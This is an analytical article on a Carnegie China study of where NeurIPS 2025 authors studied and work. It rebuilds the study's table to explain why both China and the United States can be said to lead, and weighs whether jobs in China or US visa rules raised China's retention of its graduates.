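Jagran may have drawn on Ma's Washington Post article, which the Chinese portal 凤凰网 had summarised three days earlier. Jagran's article and the Chinese summary both compared AI talent with oil, gold and rare minerals, featured Kaiming He and Fei-Fei Li, and rounded China's 57% to about 60%. Jagran's examples went beyond those in the summary, so it may have used other material as well. If Jagran did use Ma's article, it emphasised America's good fortune where the Chinese summary had emphasised China's strength.

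### Which figure came first

Reporters who wrote that China had overtaken the United States mostly led with the shares of researchers working in each country. The Information and The News International both gave these shares near the top, and Stan also began with where researchers work. IANS instead led with the failure to attract foreigners, and the first figure it cited from the study was the 30-to-1 ratio.

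Jagran and 凤凰网 both led their accounts of the study with China's share of first degrees, 57%. Readers who think of a country's graduates as its own will see a Chinese lead in that figure, while those more interested in where graduates end up may see a supply of talent for American laboratories.

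## How both headlines can be true

China has more of the sampled researchers because it keeps a very large number of its own graduates. The United States attracts more, and about two-thirds of the researchers working there earned their first degrees in another country. Both facts come from one table of where people studied and where they work. Ma and Yang give only some of the table's entries in their text, but most of the others can be calculated and checked against the chart counts that 헤럴드경제 printed.

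### Rebuilding the table

The Information reported that 40.6% of the researchers worked in China and 34.2% in the United States. In a sample of 10,280, that is about 4,174 and 3,516 people. If a net figure is the number working in a country minus the number who originated there, China's net loss of 1,729 implies 5,903 researchers of Chinese origin, and the American net gain of 2,145 implies 1,371 of US origin. Those are 57.4% and 13.3% of the sample, which match the shares of origin in the study's charts. The charts show 3,514 people working in the United States, which gives 1,369 of US origin. The difference of two people is due to rounding.

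This match confirms that the net figures compare two totals and do not count moves made in 2025. If China had lost 1,729 researchers during 2025, it would have started the year with 5,903, or 57% of the sample, and the United States would have started with 13%. The American share would then have fallen from 46% in 2022 to 13% at the start of 2025 and recovered to 34% by the end of it.

The table below combines counts from the chart with calculated figures. The entries marked "about" are based on rounded numbers (21.2% of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and the 30-to-1 ratio), so they could be off by a few people.

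| First degree in | Work in China | Work in the US | Work elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,056 | about 1,251 | about 596 | 5,903 |
| United States | about 42 | 1,214 | about 113 | 1,369 |
| Other countries | about 76 | about 1,049 | about 1,883 | 3,008 |
| Total | 4,174 | 3,514 | 2,592 | 10,280 |

### Retaining and recruiting

The researchers working in a country are made up of those it retained, who took their first degrees there, and those it recruited, who took theirs somewhere else.

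The rounded figures in the study's text give a rough estimate of how many researchers in each country started there and how many came from elsewhere. At a retention rate of 69%, about 4,070 of the researchers working in China started there, which leaves between 70 and 130 from elsewhere, allowing for rounding. At 89%, about 1,220 of those working in the United States started there, which leaves about 2,300 from elsewhere, or two-thirds of the total. The chart's counts of 118 and 2,300 are consistent with these estimates.

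China retained 2,842 more researchers than the United States did, and the United States recruited 2,182 more than China did, so China led by 660 in total. Reporters who wrote that China had overtaken the United States were describing the total, while those who wrote that China struggled to recruit foreigners were describing only recruitment.

About 1,251 researchers of Chinese origin work in the United States, and about 42 of US origin work in China. The difference of roughly 1,209 accounts for 56% of the American net gain and 70% of the Chinese net loss.

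### What changed after 2022

China's work share rose by 13.5 points between 2022 and 2025, about half because its share of origin grew and about half because its retention rate rose. The work share equals the share of origin multiplied by the retention rate, plus the small share China recruits. The share of origin rose by 11.1 points, which contributed 7.0 points when multiplied by the average retention rate of the two years, 62.7%. Retention rose by 12.1 points, which contributed 6.3 points when multiplied by the average share of origin, 51.9%. Recruiting added about a quarter of a point.

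The split depends slightly on how the calculation treats the roughly 1.3 points that came from the two changes acting together, because the additional graduates also stayed at the higher rate. The calculation above divides those points equally between origin and retention. If all of them were assigned to origin, it would account for 57% of the rise and retention for 42%; if all were assigned to retention, the shares would be 47% and 52%.

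The American share can be divided in a similar way. The study's takeaways give no American retention rate for 2022, so the table below assumes it was the same as the 2025 rate, 88.7%. MacroPolo's original 2022 figures, as WRAL TechWire reported them, imply a rate close to that, about 86%.

| Group, as a percentage of the whole sample | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In China, Chinese origin | 26.2 | 39.5 |
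| In China, other origin | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| In the US, US origin | about 17.6 | 11.8 |
| In the US, Chinese origin | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| In the US, other origin | about 14.1 | 10.2 |

Nearly half of the 12-point American decline came from the smaller share of authors whose first degree was American. The decline in Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States accounted for only 2.5 points, because the pool of Chinese-origin researchers had grown so much. If Chinese-origin researchers had still gone to the United States at the 2022 rate, those working there would have made up about 18% of the sample instead of 12%.

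The United States would have kept a clear lead over China if only one of the two main changes had happened. If Chinese-origin researchers had been divided among countries as they were in 2022, the lead would have been about 40% to 34%. If the mix of researchers' origins had stayed the same, it would have been about 39% to 33%.

The table also shows that the United States was still recruiting far more researchers than China, but that its share of those who had started out in neither country fell from about 42% in 2022 to 35% in 2025. The exact size of the fall depends on the assumed retention rate, but the share fell unless the United States kept every one of its own graduates in 2022.

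The US share of authors can fall without researchers leaving the country in large numbers. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo, and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same pace, the number working in the United States rose by about 60% while the number working in China more than tripled. The number in the United States would have fallen only if the total had grown by less than 36%.

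### A larger part of the American workforce, a smaller part of the Chinese

The 1,251 US-based researchers of Chinese origin make up 36% of the study's US-based researchers, up from 32% in 2022, but only 21% of all its researchers of Chinese origin, down from 32%. Their share of the whole sample fell by about a sixth, but the share of other US-based researchers fell by almost a third, so the proportion of US-based researchers who are of Chinese origin rose.

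The share of Chinese-origin researchers who worked outside China fell from 43% to 31%. Most of that drop was in the share working in the United States, which fell by 10.6 points. The share working in other foreign countries fell by only 1.5 points, from 11.6% to 10.1%.

The four-point rise depends on the figure used for 2022. Ma and Yang evidently started from 32%, the 2022 figure in their chart. But WRAL TechWire reported in 2024 that researchers from China made up 38% of those working in the United States, up from 27% three years before. Measured against 38%, the share fell by about two points by 2025. Ma and Yang's comparison is probably better if they processed both years in the same way, but the rise is one of the less secure results in the study.

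The fall in the proportion of Chinese-origin researchers going to the United States is much better supported. The proportion fell by a third from the study's baseline, and by slightly more from MacroPolo's original figures, which imply that about 34% of them worked there in 2022.

### The 30-to-1 ratio per head

The 30-to-1 ratio compares groups of very different sizes. The sample has 4.3 researchers of Chinese origin for each one of US origin, so the ratio would be 4.3 to 1 even if both groups were equally likely to work in the other country. Researchers of Chinese origin were also about seven times as likely to work in the United States (21%) as researchers of US origin were to work in China (3%), and 4.3 times 7 is about 30.

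The same adjustment for 2022 turns 46 to 1 into about 20 to 1. The imbalance per head therefore fell by almost two-thirds. The published ratio fell by only a third because growth in the Chinese-origin group pushed it up.

The per-head fall is also harder to attribute to chance. The counts of US-origin researchers in China are very small, about ten in 2022 and 42 in 2025, so the plausible range for the per-head ratio is wide, roughly 11 to 41 in 2022 and 5 to 10 in 2025. But part of the fall comes from the lower proportion of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, which is based on much larger counts.

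The 42 are more than a quarter of the 155 US-origin researchers who work abroad, though some of them may be Chinese citizens who have gone home.

### A count at one date and a flow

All these figures are stocks, or counts of where people were at one date. A flow counts the people who moved during a period. The Straits Times confused the two in the summary line above its reprint, writing that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States "only one in China made the opposite journey". The line appeared four days before the Indian agency IANS made the same mistake by writing of a "reverse move".

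The stock of researchers in a country can change a lot without anyone moving. The 2022 and 2025 samples cover two sets of authors, and if the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers, the conference had about 2.7 times as many Chinese-origin authors in 2025 as in 2022. If everyone in the 2022 group had published again in 2025 and none had changed country, they would make up 37% of the 2025 group. China's retention rate would still reach 69% if 76% of the newcomers worked in China.

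Measuring a flow requires following the same people over time, as Sheehan and Zhuang did. Ten of their 100 researchers returned to China and, according to KrASIA, three moved to other countries. Ten returns in six years is about five every three years. At that pace, returns from the United States would account for about 1.6 points of the 12-point rise in China's retention rate between 2022 and 2025. Even three times as many returns would explain less than half of the rise. Younger researchers may return more often than this group, but most of the rise probably came from new authors who were already in China.

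### What rounding and missing records could change

Rounding makes little difference here because it changes most of the counts by only a few people, and the chart figures confirm the most important counts.

The definition of a workplace could matter more. In the first full edition of the series, the figures for the United States covered institutions with American headquarters (MacroPolo, 2020). If Ma and Yang kept that rule along with the rest of the method, a Tsinghua graduate at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as working in the United States. That would understate China's retention rate and overstate American recruiting. Chinese companies' laboratories in America would have the opposite effect.

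The largest uncertainty comes from the authors outside the sample, and it affects the headline about China's total more than the one about American recruiting. If the United States led by little more than four points among those authors, China's lead in the total would disappear. The American lead in recruiting would disappear only if China led among them by 14 points in the share of authors each country had recruited, a measure on which the United States leads by 21 points in the sample.

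Outside data support the same conclusion. The Economist's lower figure for authors who started out in China, reported by 凤凰网, would make the two countries' totals roughly equal. But recruits working in the United States would still make up about 23% of all authors, compared with about 1% for recruits working in China. To support its point that China can keep its graduates, City AM cited a figure of nearly 70%, close to the study's 69%.

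Praas and colleagues also ranked China first. They used the affiliations on every accepted paper, so missing career histories were not a problem. But they counted authorships, so a researcher with five papers counts five times, and their result cannot show how many people work in each country.

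## Whether conference authors represent the best AI researchers

Reporters on both sides of the debate wrote about "top" or "elite" AI researchers, which in the study means anyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS. Ma and Yang give three reasons for using the conference. It allows "apples-to-apples comparisons over time", and they consider its authors the people most likely to advance the technology. Using NeurIPS again also extends a series, begun with the 2019 conference, that they call the only continuous study of elite AI talent over the past six years.

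The case for using conference authors to represent the best researchers is strongest when measuring change. A flaw that stays the same from one edition to the next distorts each country's share but affects the trend much less. If NeurIPS had always missed the same proportion of company researchers, the swing towards China would still be real. Changes between 2022 and 2025 are a greater risk to the comparison. The conference doubled in size, companies may have become more secretive, and Ma and Yang changed how they sampled.

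### A bigger conference with a steady acceptance rate

The usual comparison, 2,671 accepted NeurIPS papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025, slightly exaggerates the growth. The 2022 figure covers only the main track, and the conference's fact sheet lists another 163 papers in the datasets and benchmarks track (NeurIPS, 2022). The 2025 figure almost certainly includes the smaller tracks, because it is 533 higher than the 5,290 papers KrASIA reported. Counted the same way in both years, the number of accepted papers roughly doubled.

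NeurIPS did not become much easier to get into between 2019 and 2025. MacroPolo gave its acceptance rate as 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics* puts it at about 26% in both 2023 and 2024, and KrASIA's figures imply 24.5% for 2025. Submissions grew about as fast as acceptances, reaching 21,575 in 2025 according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The official fact sheet for 2022 gives a rate of 20%, but its own totals of 2,905 accepted papers and 9,634 full submissions imply about 30%.

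These rates don't support Stan's claim that NeurIPS is the field's most selective conference. She gave no rates for rival conferences, and NeurIPS itself was more selective in 2019. MacroPolo, which chose the conference for the series, called it only "one of the most selective".

Luck also plays a large part in whose papers get in. According to an encyclopedia article, *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, a test with duplicated submissions suggested that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. That weakens the comparison with Navy Seals, because many people just inside the sample are no better than people just outside it. Luck matters less for the national shares, since it should affect every country about equally.

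The word "elite" is also ambiguous. It can mean researchers who meet a fixed standard, whose number can double as the field grows, or it can mean the best few thousand in the world. A group of 25,677 is much too large to fit the second meaning, and the national shares within it may differ from those among the top few thousand.

### A smaller share of a larger number

The American share of NeurIPS authors fell by 12 percentage points, but the number working in the United States almost certainly rose. The increase can be estimated from the 2022 author total.

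*NeurIPS 2023 and the State of AI Research* (2023), by the software company Voxel51, gives an average of 4.66 authors per paper in 2022 and 4.98 in 2023. The 3,584 papers of 2023 therefore listed about 17,850 names, belonging to 13,012 people. If the same proportion of names were repeats in 2022, the 2,834 papers in the two tracks that year had about 9,600 different authors.

| Estimated NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
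|---|---|---|
| All countries | 9,600 | 25,677 |
| Working in the United States | 4,500 | 8,800 |
| Working in China | 2,600 | 10,400 |

By this estimate, the number of authors nearly doubled in the United States and quadrupled in China. The growth in papers alone had suggested an American rise of only about 60%, but the number of authors grew faster than the number of papers. Even if every author in 2022 had written only one paper, there could not have been many more than 13,200 authors that year, with about 6,100 in the United States. The 2025 figure would still be more than 40% higher.

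These estimates assume that the sample's shares hold for the whole conference, but the rise in the number of authors working in the United States doesn't depend much on that assumption. The number would have fallen from 6,100 only if fewer than 17% of authors outside the 2025 sample worked in the United States, half the share in the sample.

The number of authors was also growing across computer science. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes most of the increase in the field's papers between 2022 and 2025 to this growth, with only a modest rise in output per person. The United States lost share in a field that was adding people very quickly, and the figures give no evidence that American AI research shrank.

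### Company researchers who do not publish

Leading AI companies don't publish much of their frontier work, so a count of conference authors may miss many of the people who build the best models. China's lead in the sample is 6.4 percentage points, or about 1,650 people across all of NeurIPS. Counting researchers of the same standard who don't publish there would erase that lead if American companies employed about 1,650 more of them than Chinese companies do.

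That number is small for the industry. An article on the Chinese portal NetEase described a count of AI researchers in which Microsoft had 714 in China, 29% of its worldwide total. That implies about 2,460 researchers at Microsoft alone.

The people who worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 give some idea of who is missing from a sample of conference authors. Only 15% of the GPT-5 contributors had any Chinese degree, according to the Economist analysis cited by 凤凰网, while 36% of the US-based researchers in the Carnegie China study had a Chinese first degree, which is a narrower criterion. OpenAI's staff are clearly not typical of American NeurIPS authors, but they may not be typical of other companies' staff either. Meta's Superintelligence Lab may differ from those authors in the opposite direction, if the leaked list of its first members is right.

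Two counts of the same conference rank Google differently. It came seventh among institutions in the Carnegie China study, but KrASIA cites data from the site AI World that put it second, behind Tsinghua. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, explain that AI World counted every affiliation on each paper, so a professor with a second post at Google counted for both employers. They add that many leading authors now hold two posts in this way. Ma and Yang may have assigned these people to their universities, which would hardly change the American total. Or their sample may have left out many Google researchers whose records were incomplete, in which case it would understate the American share.

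Secrecy probably hides more researchers in the United States than in China. According to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), an index of AI papers showed that Chinese research still comes mainly from universities and public institutes, while company researchers are more widely involved in American research. Two companies dropped out of the Carnegie China study's top ten, which fits the idea that companies became more secretive, but this would also have happened if they had published as much as before while Chinese universities published more. Some Chinese companies still publish important work. For example, a researcher from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025.

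The best reply to this objection is that companies recruit from the group Ma and Yang count. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used data on 150,000 computer science researchers and found a major shift of AI talent towards top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted who would move. But a researcher who joins a company and stops publishing drops out of the next edition of Ma and Yang's study. NeurIPS is therefore a better guide to the people frontier laboratories might hire than to those already working there.

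### Student authors

Which country is ahead may depend on whether the doctoral students in the sample are counted. City AM reported that nearly half of China's AI researchers were still in education, compared with around 30% in the West. If the same were true of the NeurIPS authors, those in the United States who had finished their education would make up about 24% of the sample, slightly more than the 21% or 22% in China.

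This calculation is rough, because City AM's percentages may describe a wider group of researchers and "the West" includes Europe. But the conclusion doesn't depend on students making up as much as half of China's authors. With 30% of US-based authors still in education, the two countries would have equal numbers of non-student authors if students made up 41% of those in China.

Students do much of the field's research, so leaving them out altogether would be hard to justify. More importantly, many of them have yet to decide where to build a career. The website *China AI Atlas*, which uses the same kind of OpenReview records, estimates that 1,480 of the Chinese-affiliated researchers in its data belong to the doctoral class of 2025, compared with 164 in the class of 2015. It warns that many people in recent classes have not reached the point of returning or staying. China's retention rate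 of 69% could fall if today's students leave for jobs abroad, or rise if those now studying abroad go home.

### Co-authors and missing records

Ma and Yang give every author the same weight, regardless of how much each contributed. This favours countries with large teams, and teams have been growing fastest in Asia. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the number of co-authors on computer science papers before and after the end of 2022. The upward trend became about 40% steeper in Asia. It steepened almost as much in North America, but only the Asian change passed the paper's strict test of statistical significance.

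The Economist's own analysis of NeurIPS 2025 avoids the problem by counting only first authors, who have usually done most of the work. It found 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States. With one first author per paper, those are 37% and 31% of the 5,823 total, and City AM also gives 37% for China. China's lead is 5.9 percentage points on this count and 6.4 in the Carnegie China study, so team size can explain very little of it.

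The first-author count also helps address the bias that missing records may have introduced into the 2025 sample. Adjusting the sample to The Economist's lower figure for authors who started out in China would put both China and the United States at about 36%. The first-author count gives a similar share for China but a much lower one for the United States. Missing records alone are therefore unlikely to explain China's lead.

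Out-of-date OpenReview profiles are a smaller worry, because a researcher who forgets to add a new job is counted in the wrong country only if that job is in a different country from the last one.

### The narrower top tier in MacroPolo's 2022 edition

MacroPolo treated NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers and identified a smaller group as roughly the top 2%. In 2022 the United States was "far and away the leading destination" for the smaller group, and its lead there was larger than among all authors. The 2% probably refers to authors whose papers the organisers chose for oral presentation. NeurIPS lists 184 such papers in the main track that year, or 1.8% of submissions.

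Other data from the period show a similar pattern. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that the five institutions producing the most AI articles between 2017 and 2022 were all Chinese. American institutions held more of the top places when ranked only by highly cited articles, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences stayed first.

Ma and Yang do not mention a narrower tier in their takeaways for 2025. This is a serious omission, because data on one could show whether China's lead extends to the top of the field or exists only in the broad group below it. They could not simply have repeated the earlier method, because the organisers chose far fewer papers for oral presentation in 2025. Paper Copilot counts 77 in the main track, less than half a percent of submissions. It also lists 683 "spotlight" papers, the next level down. Together the two groups make up 3.5% of submissions,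 and a sample of 40% of their authors would include more than a thousand people.

Without that comparison, the finding that the United States leads at the very top applies only to 2022. It should not be quoted as a description of the field today, but the 2025 totals do not show that the lead has disappeared.

### Other counts of AI researchers

The Economist's count supports the study on several points, but it comes from the same conference and leaves out the same company researchers. It probably also contains an even higher proportion of students, who are often first authors. Its starting figure, that 29% of authors in 2019 had started out in China, may not be independent either, because MacroPolo published the same figure for that year.

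According to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), Digital Science's 2025 report used Dimensions, the company's large database of publications, so its count does not depend on NeurIPS. The latest figures show 51,000 active researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of more than three to one. In the Carnegie China study, the ratio is less than 1.2 to one.

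The American figure looks too low to be a full count. About 8,800 people working in the United States had papers at NeurIPS 2025. If the count were complete, they would make up more than 60% of the country's active AI researchers, and a NeurIPS paper would do little to identify an elite. More likely, Digital Science uses a definition of "active" that leaves out many of these authors. The Chinese figure has also risen very fast, from 30,000 in Information Today's summary of the 2025 report to 51,000 little more than a year later, so the definition may have changed as well as the number of researchers.

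Other databases give very different results. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, cites a UN-linked study that puts the United States ahead and an analysis in Nature that puts China ahead. NetEase's article, which seems to describe the same UN-linked study, also reports that China ranks second. That study covers publications from 2015 to 2024, and such a long period favours the country that was ahead at the start.

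| Count | Who is included | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie China study | NeurIPS 2025 authors with complete records | 4,174 | 3,514 |
| The Economist | NeurIPS 2025 first authors | 2,152 | 1,810 |
| Digital Science | Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 |
| UN-linked study, cited by AI CERTs | AI professionals | 53,000 | 63,000 |
| Nature, cited by AI CERTs | AI researchers | 105,000 | 94,000 |

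The last three counts are independent of NeurIPS, but they cover much broader groups, so they cannot confirm who leads among the best researchers. Digital Science and the UN-linked study also rely on published work, so they can miss company staff who don't publish. The list of GPT-5 contributors is better evidence about those staff, though it covers only one company.

### Xi Chunying's objection

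The economist Xi Chunying, in his July essay for 虎嗅网, accepted the trend in the earlier charts but not that China leads overall. He wrote that China trains very large numbers of engineers, has complete supply chains and can turn research into products quickly. The United States, he wrote, is stronger in original research, advanced chips, computing power and capital, and it attracts talented people from everywhere, including China. He expected movement between the two countries to become more balanced as more Chinese graduates stayed at home and some established scientists returned, but he gave no figures for how many had done so.

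Xi mainly objects to the conclusion that readers drew from the charts, since he called papers only the starting point of innovation and talent only the foundation of competition. Most of his criticism would still hold if the charts had counted exactly the right people. He also complained that the first chart counted only first authors, but this applies less to the Carnegie China study, which includes all co-authors and still shows a lead of similar size.

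### Chinese participation in NeurIPS 2026

The future of the series depends on Chinese researchers continuing to send their work to NeurIPS, and in 2026 some Chinese organisations urged them not to. According to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, several academic groups condemned a measure they saw as unfair to Chinese scholars and discouraged people from attending in future. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential body with government ties, said it would stop paying for travel to the conference and would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers when evaluating researchers for funding.

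The effect on the study may be small, because the association's decision on research credit applied only to 2026. The three full editions used the 2019, 2022 and 2025 conferences, and at that pace the next would use NeurIPS 2028.

A longer boycott would damage the comparison over time that Ma and Yang value most. Researchers in China would have a reason to publish elsewhere, while Chinese researchers in the United States would not. The share of authors working in China and the country's retention rate would both fall, making it look as if Chinese researchers were leaving when they had only changed conferences. Counting authors at a second large conference alongside NeurIPS would show the difference.

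## Whether jobs in China or US visa rules caused the change

Higher retention accounts for about half of the rise in China's work share. Ma and Yang write that the higher retention is "likely due to two factors": Chinese graduates can find jobs more easily in a booming AI industry at home, and tighter visa rules make it harder for them to come to the United States. Ma and Yang cannot test either factor with their data, which contain no figures on job offers, pay, visa applications or refusals.

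About 715 more Chinese-origin researchers in the sample worked in China in 2025 than would have at the 2022 retention rate. At 2022 rates, about 625 of them would have been in the United States and 90 in other countries.

### Jobs and pay in China

The evidence on pay is thin. Ma said salaries at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, but The News International, which reported the remark, gives no salary figures. The comparison looks doubtful for the highest-paid researchers, because Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, describes nine-figure pay packages for leading AI researchers. Very few people get such offers, though, and Ma may well be right about a typical NeurIPS author. A survey of what new PhDs earn in Beijing and California would help settle the point.

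Chinese AI and chip companies also give their engineers shares to keep them, as Stan reported in her article on the study. Companies do this when their staff have other offers, so the awards are a sign of strong demand for engineers. But those offers could come from other Chinese companies as well as American ones, so the awards don't show that anyone would otherwise have emigrated.

Ambition may influence where Chinese AI talent works as much as pay does. A Financial Times writer argued in CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. Sheehan and Zhuang similarly argue that researchers can now work at the forefront of AI in China without moving across the world or needing a second language.

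Industry jobs do not explain the sample well, because so many of the people in it are at universities. The study's top ten institutions include five Chinese universities and no Chinese companies. City AM's figures suggest that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education. Students may have stayed in China because they hope to work in its AI industry, but they may also have stayed for the quality of its university laboratories.

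Better Chinese universities could also raise the retention rate without changing anyone's decision to stay or leave. Suppose 40 of 100 Chinese graduates leave for American doctorates and all publish at NeurIPS, while only 40 of the 60 who stay do. The study would record a retention rate of 50%. If Chinese universities improved until all 60 published at NeurIPS, the rate would rise to 60%.

Something like this has probably happened. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, describes a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford which found that China now produces frontier-model researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. The growth of NeurIPS also supports this. If the conference had about 9,600 authors in 2022, the number of Chinese-origin authors working in China rose from about 2,500 to 10,100 in three years, and the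 number working in the United States rose from about 1,400 to 3,100. Even on the highest plausible count of authors for 2022, the number working in the United States grew by about 60%.

Chinese researchers therefore kept coming to the United States. Some of the 3,100 were surely in the country already and had only recently begun to publish, but the American number still grew, though much more slowly than the number in China. If visa rules had any effect, they must have kept the American number lower than it would otherwise have been.

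### The 2020 proclamation

The only measure Ma and Yang link to on tighter visa rules is a proclamation that Trump signed in his first term and that the Federal Register published on 4 June 2020. It suspends entry on student and exchange visas for Chinese nationals coming for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for, done research for or received money from an organisation in China that supports "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of turning civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates are exempt.

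Trump justified the measure on security grounds. He wrote that the Chinese authorities use some graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to collect American technology and intellectual property, partly to modernise the Chinese military.

The proclamation could help explain a change that came after the 2022 conference, even though it took effect two years before it, because its effect should build up slowly. American doctorates usually take five years or more. The rule had applied to two yearly intakes of doctoral students by NeurIPS 2022 and to five by NeurIPS 2025.

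The timing of the wider trend is harder to reconcile with that explanation. Sheehan and Zhuang report where Chinese-origin authors at NeurIPS 2019 worked, which extends the Carnegie China study's figures back three years.

| Where Chinese-origin authors worked | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 37% | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| United States | 56% | 31.8% | 21.2% |
| Other countries | 7% | 11.6% | 10.1% |

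Retention rose by almost 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by 12 points between 2022 and 2025. The 2019 figures are based on fewer than 200 people and have a margin of error of about seven points, but chance cannot explain a shift of this size. The proclamation cannot explain much of the earlier, larger rise either. Most Chinese-origin authors in the United States in 2022 had probably arrived before Trump signed it, and by 2022 it had kept out only two intakes.

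The number of refusals also looks too small to explain the change. The State Department recorded nearly 2,000 visa refusals under the proclamation in the 2021 fiscal year. At that pace, the proclamation would have kept out about 10,000 people in five years, across all of science and engineering. The 625 researchers "missing" from the American part of the sample correspond to about 1,560 at the whole conference. Refusals could account for all of them only if about one in six of the people refused became a NeurIPS author in 2025, which is far too many to be plausible.

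Refusals don't capture everyone whom American policy put off, however. Some students never applied because they expected a refusal. Others could have got a visa but disliked what they heard about life afterwards. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the pressures on Chinese researchers from 2018 onwards:

- The government restricted some student visas, proposed further limits and discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Long delays in renewals left some students unsure whether they could finish their degrees.
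- Prosecutors indicted a series of Chinese researchers, and many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.
- Several Chinese engineers and researchers said that customs officers had confiscated and searched their own devices or those of people they knew.
- Both countries restricted travel early in 2020. In late 2025 there were still fewer than 30% as many daily flights between them as before the pandemic.

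Only the first of these is about visas. Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects such pressures to divide the field. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li suggests that elite researchers and founders may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers move less. If so, a policy could shrink the next generation of AI talent while barely affecting famous scientists.

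### Clues from where people went

The study's figures for third countries are rough evidence that US visa rules were not the main cause. Chinese graduates who want to leave but cannot get an American visa can try Britain, Canada or Singapore, so the proportion of Chinese-origin researchers in such countries should otherwise have risen after 2022. It fell slightly, from 11.6% to 10.1%. Researchers who might once have gone to the United States mostly stayed in China, which is consistent with China having become more attractive.

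This evidence favours jobs and universities over visas as the explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Other governments may have tightened their rules, and fewer Chinese students may have wanted to live abroad after the pandemic. Between 2019 and 2022 the proportion in third countries rose from 7% to almost 12%. Some of that rise may have come from students the United States had turned away, although the 2019 figure represents little more than a dozen people.

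The proclamation applies only to Chinese nationals, so researchers from the rest of the world are also a useful comparison. Of the researchers who started out in neither China nor the United States, about 42% worked in the United States in 2022 and 35% in 2025. That share fell by about a sixth, compared with a third among Chinese-origin researchers. Roughly half of the Chinese decline therefore matches a decline among people the proclamation could not have affected.

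The other half is specific to China and could come from visas, jobs, universities or all of them. The split is approximate because the 42% depends on an assumed American retention rate for 2022.

Ma and Yang could probably run a much better test with the records they already have. The proclamation targets people from institutions with military ties, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. If visas were the main cause, the share of graduates working in the United States should have fallen sharply after 2020 at those universities and changed less at comparable ones without such ties. If it changed by the same amount in both groups, the proclamation would be an unlikely cause.

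Without that comparison, the better guess is that opportunities at universities and companies in China raised retention more than the proclamation did. A general reluctance to go to the United States may also have raised it a good deal, but nobody has measured that effect.

### Few departures, a smaller share of newcomers

Retention could have risen because researchers went home from the United States or because fewer of China's new researchers left. Sheehan and Zhuang looked into the first possibility in December 2025 by following up the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675. They looked up each person individually, so the count still included people who had stopped publishing at NeurIPS.

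The 87 who remained in the United States had done well. Forty-one worked for companies, more than half of them at one of the seven largest technology firms. Forty were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. Ten of the other 13 had returned to China.

With a sample of 100 people, the true proportion who stayed could be from about 79% to 92%. Sheehan and Zhuang give a historical figure of around 90% for Chinese students who came to the United States for doctorates. That falls within the range, so their result shows no clear increase in departures. They had expected that they might find one, because studies covering many disciplines had found a sharp rise in Chinese researchers leaving.

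Returns on this scale explain little of the change in the wider group. If 13% of the Chinese-origin authors who were in the United States in 2019 had left and nothing else had changed, the share of the group in the United States would have fallen from 56% to about 49%. It had fallen to 21% by 2025, mainly because so many of the new authors were in China.

Sheehan and Zhuang reached the same view with less evidence. They saw signs that a larger share of talented Chinese researchers were staying in China "rather than come to America in the first place", but warned that their data on this were limited. They had no retention rate for 2022. Nine months later, Ma and Yang published one, which supports Sheehan and Zhuang's view.

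The contrast between established researchers and newcomers gives some support to the visa explanation, because better jobs in China should attract both groups, while entry rules mainly stop people who have not yet arrived. But a professor with a house, a research group and children at school in the US needs a much better offer to move than a 22-year-old choosing a doctoral programme, so better jobs in China would also attract young researchers first.

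### Rules too recent to show in the 2025 data

A Chinese student who failed to get an American visa in the summer of 2025 and began a doctorate in Beijing instead might not publish at NeurIPS until 2027 or later. If cuts to American research funding reduced the number of doctoral places, the effect on NeurIPS papers would take a similar time to appear.

McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*, cites a report by her organisation, the American Institute of Physics, on a record departure of foreign physics PhDs from the United States in the previous year. The institute suggested that worries about funding and changes in visa policy were responsible. This hints at what AI researchers might do, but they have many more employers to choose from than physicists do, so they may not leave.

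Trump cited abuse of the H-1B programme when he issued a proclamation on 19 September 2025 requiring employers to pay $100,000 before a new H-1B worker could enter the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments* (2025). A federal judge ruled the fee unlawful in June 2026. Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* that appeals judges had refused on 24 July to suspend the judge's decision. The administration nevertheless renewed the blocked fee in September, according to Anderson (2026) in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*.

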